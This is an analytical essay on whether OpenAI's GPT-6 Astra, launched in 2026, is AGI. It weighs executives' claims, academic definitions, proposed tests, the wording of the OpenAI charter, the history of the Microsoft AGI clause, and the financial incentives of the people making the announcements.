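OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He also said at the briefing that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

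When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Greg Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this answer from the technology site The New Stack. Android Authority adds that Brockman stopped short of declaring Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf. Speaking for himself, he was firmer, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was vaguer about which model would qualify as AGI. He said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but that somewhere in there OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

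吴 distinguishes the technical claim "Astra is AGI", which needs a definition and a test result to support it, from "We have entered the AGI era", a judgement about the times that no test could refute. Brockman mostly made the second claim.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the technical claim on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had trained it on. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times that Huang had declared AGI. His standard in 2024 was passing almost every exam that people set, and in March 2026 it was being able to create a company worth $1 billion. He didn't mention a standard in September.

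Sam Altman sounded less interested in the word. Shortly before the launch, he told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he also called it an "irrelevant marketing term", while 吴 writes that he only came close to saying so. But Siegler observes that Altman, like Brockman, was already presenting the moment as one that people would look back on as AGI's arrival.

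The AGI Society found that neither September claim came with a specific definition, test or threshold. In *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), The Next Web says it thinks Brockman was using one of OpenAI's phrases, systems "generally smarter than humans". That phrase would hardly clarify his claim. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans it refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and what tools the system may use.

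Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, whose games supplied the launch's most striking score, wrote that the evidence for AGI wasn't there yet. The Next Web also contrasts Huang with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose essay, published the same day, called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns. But Pachocki's essay is about how fast companies should develop AI, and someone who believed AGI had arrived would have even more reason to urge caution.

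### The case for yes

Four academics at the University of California San Diego made the best argument before Astra came out that AGI had arrived. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from the fact that individual people count as generally intelligent. No person is free of error or can do every cognitive task, and very few make revolutionary discoveries. A definition of general intelligence that required all of these things would exclude every human.

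They require breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in several fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Erika Johnson, who summarises the commentary for the university, explains that they weigh evidence in three tiers, as people do when judging each other, rather than looking for one decisive test.

The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual human participants. That the model outscored people also suggests that the test measures something other than intelligence. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in multiple fields. Chen and colleagues judged that frontier models had reached both tiers. They treated the superhuman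 tier, which requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, as optional because hardly anyone reaches it.

The autumn's proofs have strengthened their case. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis has produced a result at the top tier, even if a mathematician guided it much of the way. Several of those proofs came from models the public can't use, so they are better evidence for the claim that *some* AI is generally intelligent than for Huang's claim about Astra.

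In their commentary, Chen and colleagues also respond to the complaint that models state falsehoods confidently. They argue that people have false memories and cognitive biases, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They think the demands for perfect reliability and instant learning come from industry, where leaders set the standard by what would be profitable.

Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president, argues that a program trained only on text should turn out general because language is an "AGI-complete" task, one that makes all other tasks possible once a system has mastered it. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since someone who loses language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs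 for tasks they do poorly.

The consultancy Forrester also says AGI has arrived, but only by a much lower standard. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that Forrester published in August 2025, whereas Huang applied no published criteria. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously "across domains", but its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Astra probably meets that standard, as would plenty of software that nobody would call general.

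### Knowing many things and learning new ones

The sceptics' best reply to Chen and colleagues is that people are general because of what they can learn, rather than what they already know. No person can do every job, but someone who knows nothing about bookkeeping can take a post at a small firm, make mistakes for a few months and become a decent bookkeeper. The same person could have become a decent electrician instead.

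The older definitions support this reading. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite this definition in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, and accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the concept until current models fit.

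When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends, Brockman replied that the learning mechanism is a detail. He cares more about whether the whole system learns from its user and adapts, which he thinks it can do with a file of written notes. He said that two years ago people would have insisted that models needed to take in far more text at once, but notes have instead gone "unreasonably far".

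Notes do get a system through a long game or programming project, but they have worked less well at helping it get better at a job. The AI shop manager Luna, for example, needed a person to remind it of its own lateness policy. Another of Brockman's examples also weakens his case. OpenAI spent much of the year writing instructions that showed its models how the company likes things done, then found that many of them now make Astra's work worse. Brockman presented this as a model outgrowing instructions it once needed, which is accurate. But it also shows that written experience can go out of date and do harm, and that someone or something has to notice when this happens.

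Forrester's verdict on this point is fair. Astra taught itself the rules of unfamiliar games, which is learning by any ordinary standard, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. A direct test would be to give an agent the same job for three months, let it keep any notes, and compare its work in the last week with its work in the first. A human trainee would normally improve a lot in that time.

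Joscha Bach, one of the early adopters of the term AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact and would need far less text than a person does, whereas today's models have been trained on most of the internet. This is a good objection to the claim that models learn as efficiently as people, but a weaker one to the claim that they are intelligent, since Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence has to work the human way. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Because Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, the first remark comes close to conceding human-level ability.

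### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The pigeons then sorted new photographs correctly, but few would infer that the birds could reason about people. A model might likewise give an expert's answers without an expert's judgement.

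Their best example is a study comparing how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm ratings even when told that the evidence was uncertain. That difference would matter to an employer, because a colleague who is confidently wrong does more harm than one who asks. But a better test of behaviour would detect it, so it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. The study dates from 2025, and someone would have to repeat it on current models.

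Marcus doesn't reject behavioural evidence in practice either. His bet with Brundage sets ten tasks for a system, with no condition on how it does them.

Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and on the ARC games Astra wrote out objects and rules in its own algebraic shorthand. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by the forum user gleem, quotes a first reaction in which Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He accepted that multiple reports pointed to a genuine advance, but still wanted to see more. When Huang made his claim a few days later, Marcus answered that it came with "no evidence and no definitions".

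Other parts of the reply to Chen and colleagues are now out of date. It dismisses AI proofs of open problems partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity, an explanation that doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is an economic forecast and can't show what a later model can do. The complaint about dependence on people holds up better, because agents still rely heavily on someone to set the task, judge the result and correct it.

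Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to his ten tasks, several of which it says look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right about the difficulty of tasks such as writing a prizeworthy novel. But its claim that he shifted the debate after the definition doesn't fit the dates, because Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared.

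Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, says he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is very likely right. Walsh doubts that Astra meets the strict standard of matching *all* human cognitive capabilities, and one such failure would be enough to show that it doesn't. But that failure would barely weaken the claim that a model is competent at *most* cognitive tasks.

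Rebecca Johnson doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it against. If she's right about the definitions, the question can't be answered yet, and answering no with confidence would be as unfounded as Huang's yes.

### Tests that Astra hasn't taken

Because researchers don't agree on one test for AGI, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with many of the tests they have proposed. For two of the older ones, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something that its designers can't explain through its design. Astra hasn't been tested directly on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Anyone who announces AGI should have these results first, although their absence doesn't mean that Astra failed.

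Several of the proposed tests require a body. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Steve Wozniak of Apple, a machine walks into an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. The society's list also includes benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. Chen and colleagues respond by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted. His example shows that motor control shouldn't be a requirement, but the Coffee Test also measures practical knowledge. Hawking could have told a visitor where to look for the filters and what to do if there were none. A fairer version of the test would let a model see through a camera and direct a person's hands, so that a failure couldn't be blamed on the lack of a body.

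Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, judges Astra by the Marcus-Brundage list and concludes that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", though he finds the models astounding. Over the launch weekend he also had GPT-5.6 move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is little evidence about Astra, a different model whose main advance was in operating a computer.

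### OpenAI's charter, term by term

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People often misquote it. Forlini's report on the launch replaces "most" with "all" and "outperform" with "as well as or better". The Next Web gives the charter's wording as "generally smarter than humans", and Information Age drops "highly". Each change would affect the verdict on whether AGI has arrived, because every term in the definition can be read leniently or strictly.

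| Term | Easier reading | Harder reading |
|---|---|---|
| Highly autonomous | Works for hours between instructions | Finishes nearly every job without rescue |
| Outperform | Is faster or cheaper | Produces better work |
| Humans | The average worker | Skilled workers with their usual AI tools |
| Most | Over half of the kinds of task | Over half of all work, weighted by pay |
| Economically valuable work | Separate tasks at a computer | Whole jobs, including physical ones |

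On the hard readings, the phrase "economically valuable work" is enough to decide whether AGI has arrived. Suppose that 40% of paid work, measured by wages, needs someone's hands or physical presence. A system without a body would then have to beat people at more than 83% of the remaining work (50/60) to pass half of the total, and no benchmark comes close to showing that.

If the definition covers only work at a computer, its most important term is "highly autonomous." When OpenAI's researchers delegated tasks of two to eight hours in October, agents finished fewer than half of them unaided. Researchers also fail at some tasks like these, so a fair comparison would need their success rate. Still, few managers would call an employee highly autonomous if they needed help with more than half of these tasks.

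Whether Astra can "outperform" people is harder to judge. AGI Society lists its scores as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, but neither figure shows how people would have done. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. The omission is odd because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work.

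If every term is read leniently, the claim that AGI has arrived is plausible but unproven. Astra is faster than people at many computer tasks, can run for hours, and may well beat the average worker at over half of them. But the evidence is against the claim if AGI must also work without people stepping in to rescue it.

Johnson objects to the definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If a country doubled its nurses' pay, work that a chatbot can't do would make up more of the country's economic value, and the same model would be further from AGI. She also asks why economic value should be the measure of general intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely avoids the term "AGI". According to 吴, he prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as better than top experts in most important fields,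 able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies.

### The clause that put a price on AGI

For years the definition of AGI had legal consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces them to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse.

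The charter's definition was far too loose for a contract on that scale. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, the companies had agreed on a more concrete one in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is far easier to check than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A company can make enormous sums without AGI, as Nvidia did with $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

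In October 2025 the companies changed the terms to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But once the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end at AGI. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI, had a strong reason to want independent verification.

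That arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Willison reads the quoted phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman's answer at the briefing confirms that reading.

By September 2026, OpenAI's Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without triggering a legal process or having to prove the claim. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel of experts for verification. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it.

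### Who gains from the announcement

Huang's post was a reply to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre there and was raising about $3 billion at the time. The Next Web remarks that lenders will prefer the birthplace of AGI to a building that houses a language model. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would come online next. 吴 spells out the implied argument that huge spending on chips produced the leap in intelligence and so justifies even more spending.

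Huang may still be right despite his financial interest as a supplier, and he knows a great deal about AI. But when someone makes a claim without a definition or a test, their judgement is the only evidence for it, so their interests matter more. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to others in the dispute. Forrester ends its verdict by inviting clients to book a guidance session, and Marcus has money and many years of argument staked on AGI not having arrived.

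Nvidia's shares fell about 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post, so if he hoped to lift them, he failed. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15% that day. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, attributed this to Astra returning OpenAI to first place after about a year behind. A lead over competitors raises a company's value whether or not its model is AGI.

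Halperin thinks interest rates are a better guide than share prices. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10% annual growth, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra hardly moved them. Roytburg also reports that the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell around major model releases, by over 0.1 percentage points on average.

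Investors evidently don't expect explosive economic growth, but they could still think AGI has arrived, since industries reorganise much more slowly than models improve.
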